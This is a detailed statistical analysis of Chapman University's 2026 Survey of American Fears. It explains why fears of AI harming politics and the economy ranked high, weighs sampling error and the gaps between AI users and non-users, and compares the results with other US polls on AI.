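Chapman first asked about AI's effects on politics and the economy in 2026, so neither item had an earlier rank. They ranked where they did because the questions were added and, probably, because competing fears fell. Chapman's data show no growth in fear of AI between 2025 and 2026, although it probably did grow a few years earlier. Brancaccio nevertheless said yes when the host of Marketplace's radio segment asked whether AI was "climbing the ranks" of American fears.

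### The effect of new questions

The jobs item was Chapman's only AI item in 2024 and 2025. It ranked below tenth in 2026, so if Chapman had repeated its 2025 questions that year, no AI fear would have been in the top ten. Biological warfare would have ranked seventh and a terrorist attack eighth, and the fears that actually ranked 11th and 12th would have ranked ninth and tenth.

A new item doesn't always rank high. In 2025 Chapman added "becoming disabled", which 42.9% of respondents feared and which ranked 32nd, and "homeless people", which 11.9% feared and which ranked last. A closer parallel to the politics item is "the outcome of the next presidential election", which was in the 2024 survey but not in those of 2022 or 2025. In 2024, 51.7% of respondents feared it, almost the same share as feared AI harming politics in 2026. Apparently, about half of respondents can report fear of a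 much-discussed political danger even if that fear hasn't been growing for years.

New items can also push old ones down the ranking. The item on AI replacing workers ranked 17th in 2025 and seems to have ranked between 19th and 25th in 2026, but at least two of the items above it in 2026 were new. Its rank could have fallen even if as many people feared it as in 2025.

### How much did the competition fall?

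The tenth most common fear had a fear share of 52.7% in 2025 and 47.3% in 2026. The table shows where the 2026 fear shares of the two AI items would have ranked in earlier years, based on Chapman University's complete lists.

| Year | Fear share in tenth place | Rank of 51.9% (politics) | Rank of 49.7% (economy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 51.5% | 10th | 12th |
| 2024 | 52.5% | 14th | 16th |
| 2025 | 52.7% | 13th | 17th |
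| 2026 | 47.3% | 3rd | 7th |

Each rank for the earlier years is where the item would have placed if Chapman had added it alone. If Chapman had added both items, the economy item would have ranked one place lower.

In 2023, which was more like 2026, a fear held by 51.9% of respondents would have ranked fifth. Corrupt officials led with 60.1%, and financial collapse came second with only 54.7%, according to the radio station KC101 (2023). The same percentage can therefore rank third in one year and 14th in another.

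To see whether the fall in 2026 was more than chance, the changes have to be compared with their margins of error. This is simpler than comparing two fears within one wave. The two waves have separate samples, so there is no overlap to worry about and the variances just add up:

margin of error of the change = 1.96 × √(d₁p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + d₂p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here d is the design effect, and the small numbers stand for the earlier and later wave. For corrupt officials, with the 2025 design effect used for both years, this gives

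1.96 × √(1.35 × 0.691 × 0.309 / 1,015 + 1.35 × 0.611 × 0.389 / 1,221) ≈ 0.046

or ±4.6 points. For the other fears in the next table, the margin is about ±4.8 points.

| Fear | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points | Larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% | 61.1% | −8.0 | Yes |
| Economic/financial collapse | 58.2% | 50.6% | −7.6 | Yes |
| People I love becoming seriously ill | 58.9% | 51.8% | −7.1 | Yes |
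| People I love dying | 55.3% | 50.6% | −4.7 | Just short |
| Biological warfare | 52.3% | 48.2% | −4.1 | No |
| Government tracking of personal data | 52.7% | 48.9% | −3.8 | No |
| A terrorist attack | 49.9% | 47.3% | −2.6 | No |
| Another world war | 55.3% | 58.0% | +2.7 | No |

Seven of the eight fears became less common, and the average change was a fall of 4.4 points. The three largest falls would exceed sampling error even if the 2026 design effect was 2.

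These eight fears were common enough to make the 2026 top ten. Some that dropped out fell further. Fear of cyber-terrorism fell by at least 8.6 points, from 55.9% in 2025 to at most 47.3% in 2026, and fear of not having enough money for the future fell by at least 5.1 points.

Three other fears also left the top ten: Russia using nuclear weapons, pollution of drinking water, and pollution of oceans, rivers and lakes. The press accounts don't show whether Chapman asked about them in 2026. If it did, each fell by at least six points. If it didn't, AI had fewer fears to outrank, whether or not people had become less afraid of them.

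Overall, the 2025 figures were not unusually high. The tenth-ranked fear had a similar share in 2022 and 2024. Chapman University's *Survey of America Fears 2025 Key Findings* (2025) reports that more than half of respondents held each of the top ten fears in both 2024 and 2025, which first happened in 2018. In 2026, that was true of only six of the ten. Fear of corrupt officials was a partial exception in 2025, when it reached its highest level since the 2020–21 wave (79.6%). In 2026 it fell to 61.1%, about the same as in 2022 and 2023.

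Chapman did not ask about AI harming politics in 2025, so the share who feared it that year is unknown. If the share was the same as in 2026, AI would have missed the top ten had other fears not declined. But if this fear also fell by 4.4 points between 2025 and 2026, the average decline of the eight fears above, its 2025 share would have been 56.3%, enough for fourth place. With the same decline, the economy item would also have been in the 2025 top ten, at 54.1%. AI would then have entered the list a year earlier if Chapman had asked.

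A decline like this could happen if the 2026 sample was calmer than the 2025 one, or if people became less inclined to call themselves "afraid" of anything. Kranjac's remark that many fears increased counts against a uniform decline, but working out how far down the ranking the decline went would require Chapman's complete 2026 list.

### Does the war with Iran explain the changes?

The United States was at war with Iran when Chapman collected its data in April. By early August, five months into the war, three times as many Americans expected more chaos in the Middle East as expected more stability (Lange and Lewis, 2026, *As Iran war drags on, Americans are bracing for more chaos*). The war is an obvious source of the uncertainty that Bader blamed for greater fear of biological warfare and terrorism.

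A new war could well have helped fear of another world war rise to second place. Of the eight repeated fears, that one is the most directly connected to a new war, and it was the only one to become more common. But the 2.7-point rise is small enough that it could be due to chance, and the fear was already at 56% in 2022.

The war is a poor explanation for the other two fears, because a smaller share of Americans reported each of them than in 2025. Fear of Iran using nuclear weapons is a more direct test. It fell from 52.3% in 2024 to 48% in 2025, and it was at most 47.3% in 2026 because it missed the top ten. There is therefore no sign that a war with Iran made Americans more afraid of Iranian nuclear weapons.

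In October, Rasmussen Reports' *More See Foreign Terrorism as Threat Now* did describe an increase in concern about terrorism among voters after the war with Iran. But its question was about foreign terrorism, and it polled voters rather than all adults. Chapman's survey would also have missed any increase between April and October.

None of this is a reason for fear of AI to have changed. The war might have affected the AI items by making people more anxious generally, but most other common fears declined.

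### The one AI fear with a trend

The survey's best evidence is the jobs item. Chapman's comparison of 2024 and 2025 does not report a change for it, but the questionnaires in Rapoport and colleagues' reports show that the wording was identical in both years. The results are closely comparable because the item also appeared both times in a shuffled list with the same four other items, after a similar list about money and health.

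The fear share was 46.8% in 2024 and 49.2% in 2025, a rise of 2.4 points. SSRS interviewed 1,008 people in 2024, almost as many as in 2025, but their weights varied more and the design effect was 1.69. The margin of error on the change is

1.96 × √(1.69 × 0.468 × 0.532 / 1,008 + 1.35 × 0.492 × 0.508 / 1,015) ≈ 0.054

or ±5.4 points, more than twice the rise.

Other fears moved by similar amounts. Chapman University's *Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025) Compared* (2025) gives the change for 62 items, three of which are unreliable because they had a "doesn't apply to me" answer. Twenty-two of the other 59 rose by more than 2.4 points. Fear of needles rose by 4.5 points and fear of public speaking by 4.7, though neither needles nor public speaking had obviously become more dangerous.

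The jobs item's fear share fell by at least 1.9 points in 2026, to 47.3% or less. In 2022, 2024 and 2025, the 25th-ranked fear was about seven points below the tenth. If the gap was the same in 2026, the jobs item's share was between 40% and 47.3%.

A fall to 47% would be well within sampling error, but a fall to 44% or lower would probably be real. Even at 47.3%, the highest possible figure, the margin of ±4.8 points allows a true increase of at most about three points. The 2026 survey also had more AI items, which could have changed how people answered this one.

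So the jobs item doesn't support the idea that AI reached the top ten because fear of it was rising. Fear of AI's effects on politics may still have risen. For example, people could have become used to the thought of AI replacing workers while growing more worried about fake videos of candidates. But if fear of AI had surged in every area in the year before April 2026, the jobs item would probably have made the top ten.

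### An earlier rise in concern

Reported fear was much lower in 2022, however. That year, 27.6% of respondents were afraid or very afraid of "computers replacing people in the workforce", which ranked 65th. Two years later, 46.8% were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people.

The difference of 19.2 points is far too large for sampling error, but Chapman changed the technology in the question from computers to AI. People have worked alongside computers for decades, so asking about AI might have produced a higher figure in 2022 as well. Fear of "technology that I don't understand", an item whose wording stayed the same, rose from 18.7% in 2022 to 22.2% in 2024 and 25.9% in 2025. That suggests some real growth in unease about technology, though much less than the jobs figures imply.

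The best outside evidence comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked its question about concern and excitement over AI every year since 2021.

| Year | More concerned | More excited | Equally concerned and excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

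Almost all of the change happened between 2022 and 2023, when the share who were more concerned rose by 14 points. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). If the samples were that size in both years, the margin of error on a yearly change would be at least ±2.3 points, so the two-point rise from 2025 to 2026 could easily be due to chance.

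If fear of AI harming politics followed the same path, it would have jumped about three years before Chapman asked about it. The 2026 survey would then have measured, belatedly, a fear that was already common. The large gap between Chapman's jobs figures for 2022 and 2024 fits that timing, though the change of wording makes the gap hard to interpret.

Some more specific opinions changed after 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of adults who think AI will lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and Gallup (2026) also found growing concern about AI eliminating jobs. Chapman's jobs item rose by at most half a point between 2024 and 2026. These results are compatible, because someone can become surer that AI will replace workers without becoming more afraid of it. Chapman's smaller samples could also have missed a modest rise.

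Gallup's polling on trust does not fit a steady rise in public alarm about AI. The share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but it was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

Pew's yearly question is too broad to rule out a recent increase in fear of AI's effects on politics. Someone who was more concerned than excited about AI in 2023 because of jobs, and who also worried about elections by 2026, would have given the same answer both times. Chapman could start to measure such changes by repeating its politics item in 2027 with the same wording.

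## Who is more afraid, and do people who use AI fear it less?

In Chapman's 2026 survey, 46% of people who use AI at least once a week were afraid or very afraid of it harming the political process, compared with 55% of people who never use it, according to カラパイア. The gap is probably larger than sampling error, but it does not show that using AI makes people less afraid. If all adults had answered as weekly users did, this fear would have just missed the survey's top ten.

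### How large were the groups?

Neither カラパイア nor Madata.GR, which reports the same two percentages, gives the number of people in each group or any figure for occasional users, who use AI less than once a week.

Other surveys give a rough idea of how many people use AI and how many don't. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the past week. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, 27% said they never used AI tools, TechSpot reports.

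Suppose that half of Chapman's 1,221 respondents were weekly users (610 people) and 27% were never-users (330 people). With the 2025 design effect, the margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(1.35 × (0.46 × 0.54 / 610 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 330)) ≈ 0.077

or ±7.7 points. The nine-point gap exceeds that, but the true gap could be anything from about one point to about 17. Rounding adds a little more doubt, because 46% and 55% could be as little as eight points apart.

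The group sizes also determine how afraid occasional users must have been, since the three groups together have to produce the overall figure of 51.9%. In this example, occasional users make up the remaining 23%, and their fear share is

(51.9 − 0.50 × 46 − 0.27 × 55) / 0.23 ≈ 61%

Other group sizes give different results:

| Weekly users | Never-users | Occasional users | Fear share of occasional users | Margin of error on the nine-point gap |
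|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 43% | 54% | ±8.6 |
| 40% | 27% | 33% | 57% | ±8.1 |
| 50% | 27% | 23% | 61% | ±7.7 |
| 50% | 15% | 35% | 59% | ±9.6 |
| 65% | 10% | 25% | 66% | ±11.0 |
| 65% | 27% | 8% | 89% | ±7.4 |

The gap exceeds sampling error only if people who never use AI made up roughly a fifth of the sample or more. The last row combines the two outside polls, and its 89% is hard to believe. Those polls asked different questions, so Chapman's groups probably differed in size from theirs.

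In every row except the first, occasional users are more afraid than people who never use AI. This happens whenever weekly users make up more than about a third of the sample, which is likely. Fear therefore probably doesn't fall steadily as use increases, and may well be highest among occasional users. A comparison of the two extremes isn't enough to support カラパイア's summary that the more regularly people use AI, the less they fear it.

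### Why might weekly users be less afraid?

Using AI could make people less afraid of it. For example, someone who has seen a chatbot get a train timetable wrong may find it harder to imagine AI overturning an election. But people who think AI is bad for democracy may also refuse to use it, and a survey that questions each person once can't distinguish between these explanations. Chapman's researchers say they do not know whether using AI made anyone less afraid, according to カラパイア. On Marketplace, Brancaccio wondered whether familiarity builds trust or "techies are by nature techno-optimists", and said the data did not settle it.

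A third possibility is that something else affects both use and fear. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, found that older adults, women, people with less education, and people who use the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. If these groups also use AI less, users will be less afraid than non-users even if using AI doesn't change anyone's fear.

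Here is an invented example with 100 younger and 100 older adults. Within each age group, users and non-users are equally afraid.

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 30 of 75 afraid (40%) | 10 of 25 afraid (40%) |
| Older adults | 15 of 25 afraid (60%) | 45 of 75 afraid (60%) |
| All adults | 45 of 100 afraid (45%) | 55 of 100 afraid (55%) |

The bottom row looks much like Chapman's result, although age produces the whole gap.

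Age probably explains little of the gap between users and non-users. In the example, older adults are 20 points more afraid than younger ones. Pew Research Center found a difference that large in general concern about AI in 2024, when 59% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, against 39% of those under 30. By June 2026 the figures were 59% and 55%. With a four-point difference between age groups, the gap between users and non-users in the example would be only two points. Age could explain more if fear of AI in politics varies with age more than general concern does.

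Personality is another possible explanation. *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which people had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact if they were lower in neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions), less lonely, or more familiar with technology. A calm person may be more willing to try a new tool and also more likely to answer "slightly afraid" instead of "afraid".

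Chapman could use questions it already asks to check whether using AI makes people less afraid of it. If weekly AI users are also nine points less afraid of sharks, using AI is probably not the reason they fear it less.

Following the same people over time would be a better test. Chapman could return to the respondents who had never used AI in April 2026 and compare those who have since started with those who haven't. If the starters were already less afraid in April, that would suggest fear discourages use. If the two groups began equally afraid and fear then fell more among the starters, that would suggest use reduces fear. Something else, such as a new office job, could still change both a person's use of AI and their fear of it, so an experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could ask a random half of a group of non-users to use a chatbot for several months, then measure fear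 in both halves.

### Will fear fade as more people use AI?

According to カラパイア, Chapman economist Seth Benzell suggests that fear of AI may decline over time because the number of users is growing quickly.

Fear would decline as more people use AI only if use itself reduces fear, and even then the decline might be small. If every adult used AI weekly and was as likely to be afraid as current weekly users are, the share of adults who are afraid would fall from 51.9% to 46%. If only those who never use AI changed in this way, and they were 27% of adults, the share would fall by about 2.4 points.

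So far, general concern about AI has not fallen as more people use it. Rainie and Anderson report that weekly use of large language models rose from 52% of adults in early 2025 to 65% in May 2026. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily use of chatbots rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed at about half, according to Pew Research Center, and TechSpot reports that views of AI became more negative in Quinnipiac's polling.

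The trend among young adults fits Benzell's suggestion less well, because they tend to use AI more than older people do. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, and 16 points of that rise came after 2024. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%. Gallup found that trust fell too. In 2025, 30% of adults under 30 trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, and a year later 20% did. The share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

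Using AI can give people reasons to worry. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated by a chatbot, and 39% said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers. Everyday use also teaches people little about AI's effects on politics. Relying on a chatbot for recipes, for example, doesn't show someone what a campaign or a foreign government might do with the same technology.

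Chapman's work on crime suggests that fear does not always follow experience. In the 2025 findings, sociologist Ed Day notes that fear of murder was rising while the murder rate fell, and argues that fear of crime depends on how people talk about it. If fear of AI works the same way, news coverage and election campaigns could outweigh any calming effect of using AI.

Such an effect is still possible, because concern might have risen further if fewer people had used AI. The make-up of the groups also changes as use spreads, because people who were reluctant to try AI are still afraid of it when they start. The share of weekly users who are afraid could therefore rise even if no one became more afraid.

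### Why can countries with more users worry more?

Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for Microsoft between April and July 2026, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern overall, but that worry was high in Western countries.

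Wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to worry more about the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). The Netherlands, Canada and the UK were among the most worried. Negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

Among individuals, however, people who used AI frequently tended to worry less, Diego-Rosell told Gault, though he did not know which caused the other. Still, Begeek reports that 68% of daily users in the United States were worried.

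The two patterns are compatible, as another invented example shows:

| | Share who use AI | Worried users | Worried non-users | Worried overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy country | 60% | 60% | 70% | 64% |
| Poorer country | 20% | 30% | 40% | 38% |

In both countries, users are ten points less worried than non-users. Yet worry is far higher in the country with more users, because something other than use raises it among all residents there. That could be the news they see, their jobs or how much they trust their institutions. Diego-Rosell suggests that people who already feel worried or stressed may carry those feelings over to AI. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a pattern among groups also holds for the individuals in them.

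Similarly, AI use and concern can both rise over time in the United States even if each new user becomes slightly less worried. But Benzell's suggestion is about total national concern, which also depends on other influences. Any calming effect has so far been too weak to reduce that total, at least for the general concern that Pew measures.

The Western pattern is provisional. Diego-Rosell had not seen results for France or Germany when he spoke to Gault, and Gallup plans to extend the study to 140 countries.

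### Are Democrats more afraid than Republicans?

The press accounts do not break down the politics item by party, age, sex or education. Polls about AI in general suggest that Democrats are more worried than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 53% of Democrats said the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Gallup found that Republicans were the most trusting of businesses' use of AI, although their trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year.

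Unease about AI extends beyond Democrats, though. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults said in October that AI was developing too fast, and Democrats make up a smaller share of adults than that.

The party gap could be quite different for the politics item, because opinions about politics depend partly on who is in power. AP-NORC asked about trust in information from federal agencies before the 2024 presidential election and again in 2026, after the White House changed hands. The share with at least moderate trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. If Democrats are more afraid of AI harming politics, some of the difference may reflect their view of the current government.

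Any party figures that Chapman publishes may not show directly who is more afraid. In 2025 it reported that 44% of the people who feared homeless encampments were conservatives, which is different from the share of conservatives who feared encampments. If conservatives made up 44% of the sample, that figure would mean they were no more likely to fear encampments than anyone else.

### Do the same people fear corrupt officials?

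Many people must have both fears, but the two groups can't be identical, because fear of corrupt officials was 9.2 points more common.

The overlap may well be large, because distrust of powerful interests could lie behind both fears. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that voters in closely contested congressional districts thought in July 2026 that AI companies had too much influence on lawmakers.

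Party differences might reduce the overlap between people who fear corrupt officials and people who fear AI. Chapman found in 2025 that majorities "across partisan lines" feared corrupt officials, whereas YouGov found a wide gap between the parties on AI. Some Republicans may fear corrupt officials but feel fairly relaxed about AI.

The survey's data file would show how many respondents fear both corrupt officials and AI's effect on politics. If the two fears were unrelated, about 32% would have both, and AI's effect on politics would worry 52% of those who fear corrupt officials and 52% of those who don't. If 42% had both, it would worry 69% of those who fear corrupt officials and 25% of everyone else.

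Even the second result would not prove that distrust of politicians causes the fear of AI, because some people are afraid of many things. A useful check would be to compare how strongly fear of corrupt officials correlates with fear of AI's effects on politics and with fear of AI hurting the economy. If the two correlations are equally strong, the overlap probably reflects general anxiety or general distrust. If the correlation with the politics item is much stronger, distrust of the people who run the country is probably part of the reason AI ranked third.

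## Do other polls also put politics ahead of jobs?

Most other polls do not put politics ahead of jobs, but few allow a fair comparison. In the 2026 polls, worry about jobs usually ranks at or near the top, but pollsters seldom ask about harm to the political process as a whole. An August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll did find more worry about politics than jobs, as Chapman's survey does.

### Polls that rate each danger separately

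Chapman's respondents rated each fear separately. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 US adults, conducted from 13 to 18 August 2025, also asked about several possible effects of AI separately. In that poll, 77% were concerned about "political chaos caused by U.S. rivals" and 71% about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", according to GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* The poll also found that 66% worried about AI replacing in-person relationships and 61% about its electricity use.

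Politics' six-point lead over jobs is larger than sampling error. Even with the smallest possible overlap between the two fears (48%) and a design effect of 2, the margin of error on the gap would be ±3.0 points.

The mild wording of Chapman's jobs item, "replacing people in the workforce", might have lowered its fear share, but the Reuters/Ipsos jobs item was dramatic and still came behind politics. However, the Reuters/Ipsos politics item was just as dramatic and blamed foreign rivals, so some people may have reacted more to the thought of a hostile government than to AI.

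The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, also had people rate each area separately, but the results ranked in a different order. It asked what type of impact AI would have "over the next 10 years" on 13 areas of life, with answers from "very positive" to "very negative" and a middle option for equally positive and negative effects. According to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), SSRS asked 1,330 adult citizens about seven of the areas between 17 February and 20 March 2026. In a second wave, from 16 June to 19 July, it asked 1,320 people about the other six, and most of them had also taken part in the first wave. The table shows seven of the 13 results, from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

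| Area | Negative impact | Positive impact | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% | June–July |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% | June–July |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% | June–July |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 12% | June–July |
| Environmental protection and sustainability | 48% | 15% | June–July |
| The economy | 38% | 19% | February–March |
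| Effectiveness of government services | 31% | 24% | February–March |

The 13 areas don't include elections or the political process. The closest are news accuracy and government services, and more people expected harm to jobs than to either. Jobs lead news accuracy by 6.6 points before rounding, which exceeds sampling error if at least 10% of respondents expected harm to both. That overlap is almost certain, because the two percentages add up to more than 109%.

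Neither area is a good substitute for Chapman's politics item, though. A chatbot that invents medical advice makes online information less accurate without affecting politics. AI could help officials process tax returns faster while campaigns use it to mislead voters. An earlier results sheet, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), words the government item as "Government effectiveness and efficiency", which sounds even less like a question about elections. Republicans were slightly more likely to expect AI to improve government services (31%) than to damage them (26%). Among Democrats, 18% expected improvement and 37% expected damage.

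Annenberg warns against reading the 13 areas as a single ranking, because it asked about them at different times. The share of people who expected AI's overall impact on the United States to be negative barely changed, from 42% in the first wave to 39% in the second. But opinions on a specific subject could still have changed, as opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in the same four months.

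### Why the economy and jobs trade places

In Chapman's survey, more people feared AI hurting the economy than AI replacing workers. Annenberg found the reverse, with a gap of 20 points. Even if the two waves had separate samples, the margin of error on that gap would be about ±4.8 points.

A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, conducted from 17 to 20 April 2026, found the same order of concerns as Annenberg's. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports that the largest share, 63%, thought AI hurt privacy, while 56% thought it hurt job creation in the United States and 42% thought it hurt the national economy. The published results do not include politics.

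One likely reason for the difference is that Annenberg and Fox asked what AI does or will do, whereas Chapman asked what people are afraid of. The two kinds of question give quite different results for the same subject:

| | Expect a negative impact (Annenberg) | Afraid or very afraid (Chapman) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 58% | At most 47.3% |
| The economy | 38% | 49.7% |

More people expect harm to jobs than fear it, but the reverse is true for the economy. The surveys had different samples and wording, so the exact differences mean little, but the pattern makes sense. Someone might think job losses are nearly certain but manageable, and that an economic crash caused by AI is unlikely but terrifying. The 43% of Annenberg's respondents who either expected equally good and bad effects on the economy or were not sure could also still fear the bad effects.

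The same may be true of politics. If Chapman had asked whether AI would have a negative impact on the political process, the politics item might have ranked below jobs. No 2026 poll described here includes that question for both politics and jobs.

### Polls that ask a different question about each subject

Quinnipiac polled 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March 2026 and found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job openings for people, up from 56% in April 2025. Thirty-eight percent wanted the federal government to ban AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements, and another 45% wanted it to require disclosure. Quinnipiac also found that 51% opposed using AI to select military targets and 36% supported it.

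People can want a label on an advertisement without being afraid of it, so the combined 83% who wanted a ban or disclosure does not show that politics worries more people than jobs. The Quinnipiac University Poll did not ask whether AI-generated advertisements would damage elections, or whether the government should limit the use of AI to replace workers. Either question would have made the two subjects easier to compare.

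In Quinnipiac's next AI poll, released on 30 September, more people were concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). Separately, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac did not ask in these questions what kind of harm people had in mind, so a respondent who pictured election propaganda and one who pictured a terrorist designing a weapon could both have chosen the answer about humans using AI.

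From 24 to 28 September 2026, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the government's priorities instead. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting US workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, while about half did so for technological innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about human control and workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

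The reported priorities don't include protecting elections or the political process, so jobs weren't compared with a political concern. Even if they had been, people's priorities for government might not match their fears, because those priorities depend partly on what they think government can do. Someone who distrusts politicians might be very afraid of AI in politics and still not want politicians to handle it. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

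A CBS News poll came closer to comparing jobs with something political. From 13 to 15 May 2026, CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use for various purposes. For both "replace human workers with AI" and "give themselves more power", 78% said yes. These answers concern the companies' motives. They do not show how many people feared that the companies would succeed, or whether "power" meant power over politics.

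The answer also depends on which jobs question is used. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Annenberg found a smaller gap, with 58% expecting AI to harm employment and 41% of employed people worried about losing their job or some of their hours. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, 53% feared that AI could eliminate jobs in their household, according to *Over Half of Americans Fear AI Job Loss as Public Anxiety Rises*.

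A pollster could therefore change the order by choosing whose jobs to ask about. In Annenberg's results, the accuracy of news (51%) ranks below jobs in general but above people's own jobs. A question about politics has no equally personal version, because a damaged election affects the whole country.

### Choosing the biggest worries

Suppose that 45 out of 100 people fear AI's effects on both jobs and politics, but fear the effect on jobs more. Another 10 fear only the effect on politics, and 45 fear neither. Politics leads by 55 to 45 if people rate each danger separately, but jobs leads by 45 to 10 if those who are afraid must name their greatest fear.

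Rating each fear separately shows how many people have it, while asking people to choose their greatest fear shows how many put it first. A fear that many people have but few put first can lead in the first format and do badly in the second, even if people's feelings are the same in both. Fear of AI harming politics may be one of these, but Chapman's survey did not ask respondents to choose.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, the polling firm JL Partners asked more than 3,000 Americans to pick their top three concerns about AI. The figures below come from a press account, *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026), not from JL Partners' own tables.

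| Concern about AI | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Fraud | 37% |
| Inaccurate information from chatbots | 32% |
| Surveillance and monitoring | 28% |
| Robots lowering human creativity | 24% |
| Lack of transparency from AI companies | 19% |
| Chatbots' effect on education | 19% |
| AI showing political bias | 18% |

Political bias ranks last of the seven, but this does not contradict Chapman's result, because AI can harm the political process without being politically biased. For example, a foreign government could use AI to spread lies about both parties equally. Someone worried about that might have chosen inaccurate information, or even fraud. It is also unclear exactly what respondents read, because the press account first describes the item as AI "showing political bias" and later as AI influencing people's political beliefs.

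Because respondents could choose only three concerns, the 18% also leaves out anyone who was very worried about political bias but had three greater concerns. The limit means the percentages for all the options can add up to no more than 300%, so a longer list tends to lower every figure. In Chapman's survey, by contrast, every item could in theory have had a fear share of 100%.

The press account does not mention jobs, but JL Partners may still have offered them as an option. If everyone chose three concerns, the shares should add up to 300%, but the seven in the table add up to 177%. Children's safety, another option, could have received at most 37%, because fraud ranked first with that share. That leaves at least 86 percentage points for other answers. If jobs were among them, they could have ranked above or below political bias, but no higher than fraud.

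How a list divides a subject can matter just as much. In a Politico poll, 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job loss, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. As many as 53% might have chosen a single electricity option. If the list had split job loss into office jobs and factory jobs, only about 10% might have chosen each.

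### What people mention without a list

Open questions let people answer in their own words, so pollsters don't have to choose which options to offer. From 5 to 18 February 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,741 voters an open question about how they expected AI to change things in the next five years. The firm's report, *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), lists job loss and economic displacement as the most common theme, raised by about one in five of those who answered. Misinformation came second, including deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and the difficulty of telling what is real.

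This puts jobs ahead of anything political, but people answering an open question tend to write only a sentence or two, mainly about what comes to mind first. Job loss is also easy to picture. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to reporters about the AP-NORC poll, said job loss was his main concern about AI and described self-driving trucks running day and night on a nearby motorway. Few people would come up with a phrase as abstract as "harming the political process", although many might answer "afraid" if they saw it on a list.

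The results also depend on how the pollster groups the answers. Change Research counted worries about lost jobs and worries about wealth going to the owners of AI as one theme. Separating them would have made jobs' lead smaller. If it had combined misinformation with worries about the power of technology companies, a broad political theme might have come closer to first place.

Small changes to an open question can move jobs out of the top answers. When Fox News asked voters for their feelings about AI, only 5% mentioned threats to jobs, according to its *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. More people gave a general reaction, such as calling AI innovative or helpful (14%), a bad idea (14%), or frightening or dangerous (10%). *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), by the polling firm Civiqs, draws on research with more than 10,000 people between April and August 2025.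 The main reasons Americans gave for thinking AI was unsafe were inaccurate information, malicious use and too little regulation. Job loss was not among them, perhaps because people do not think of unemployment as a safety problem.

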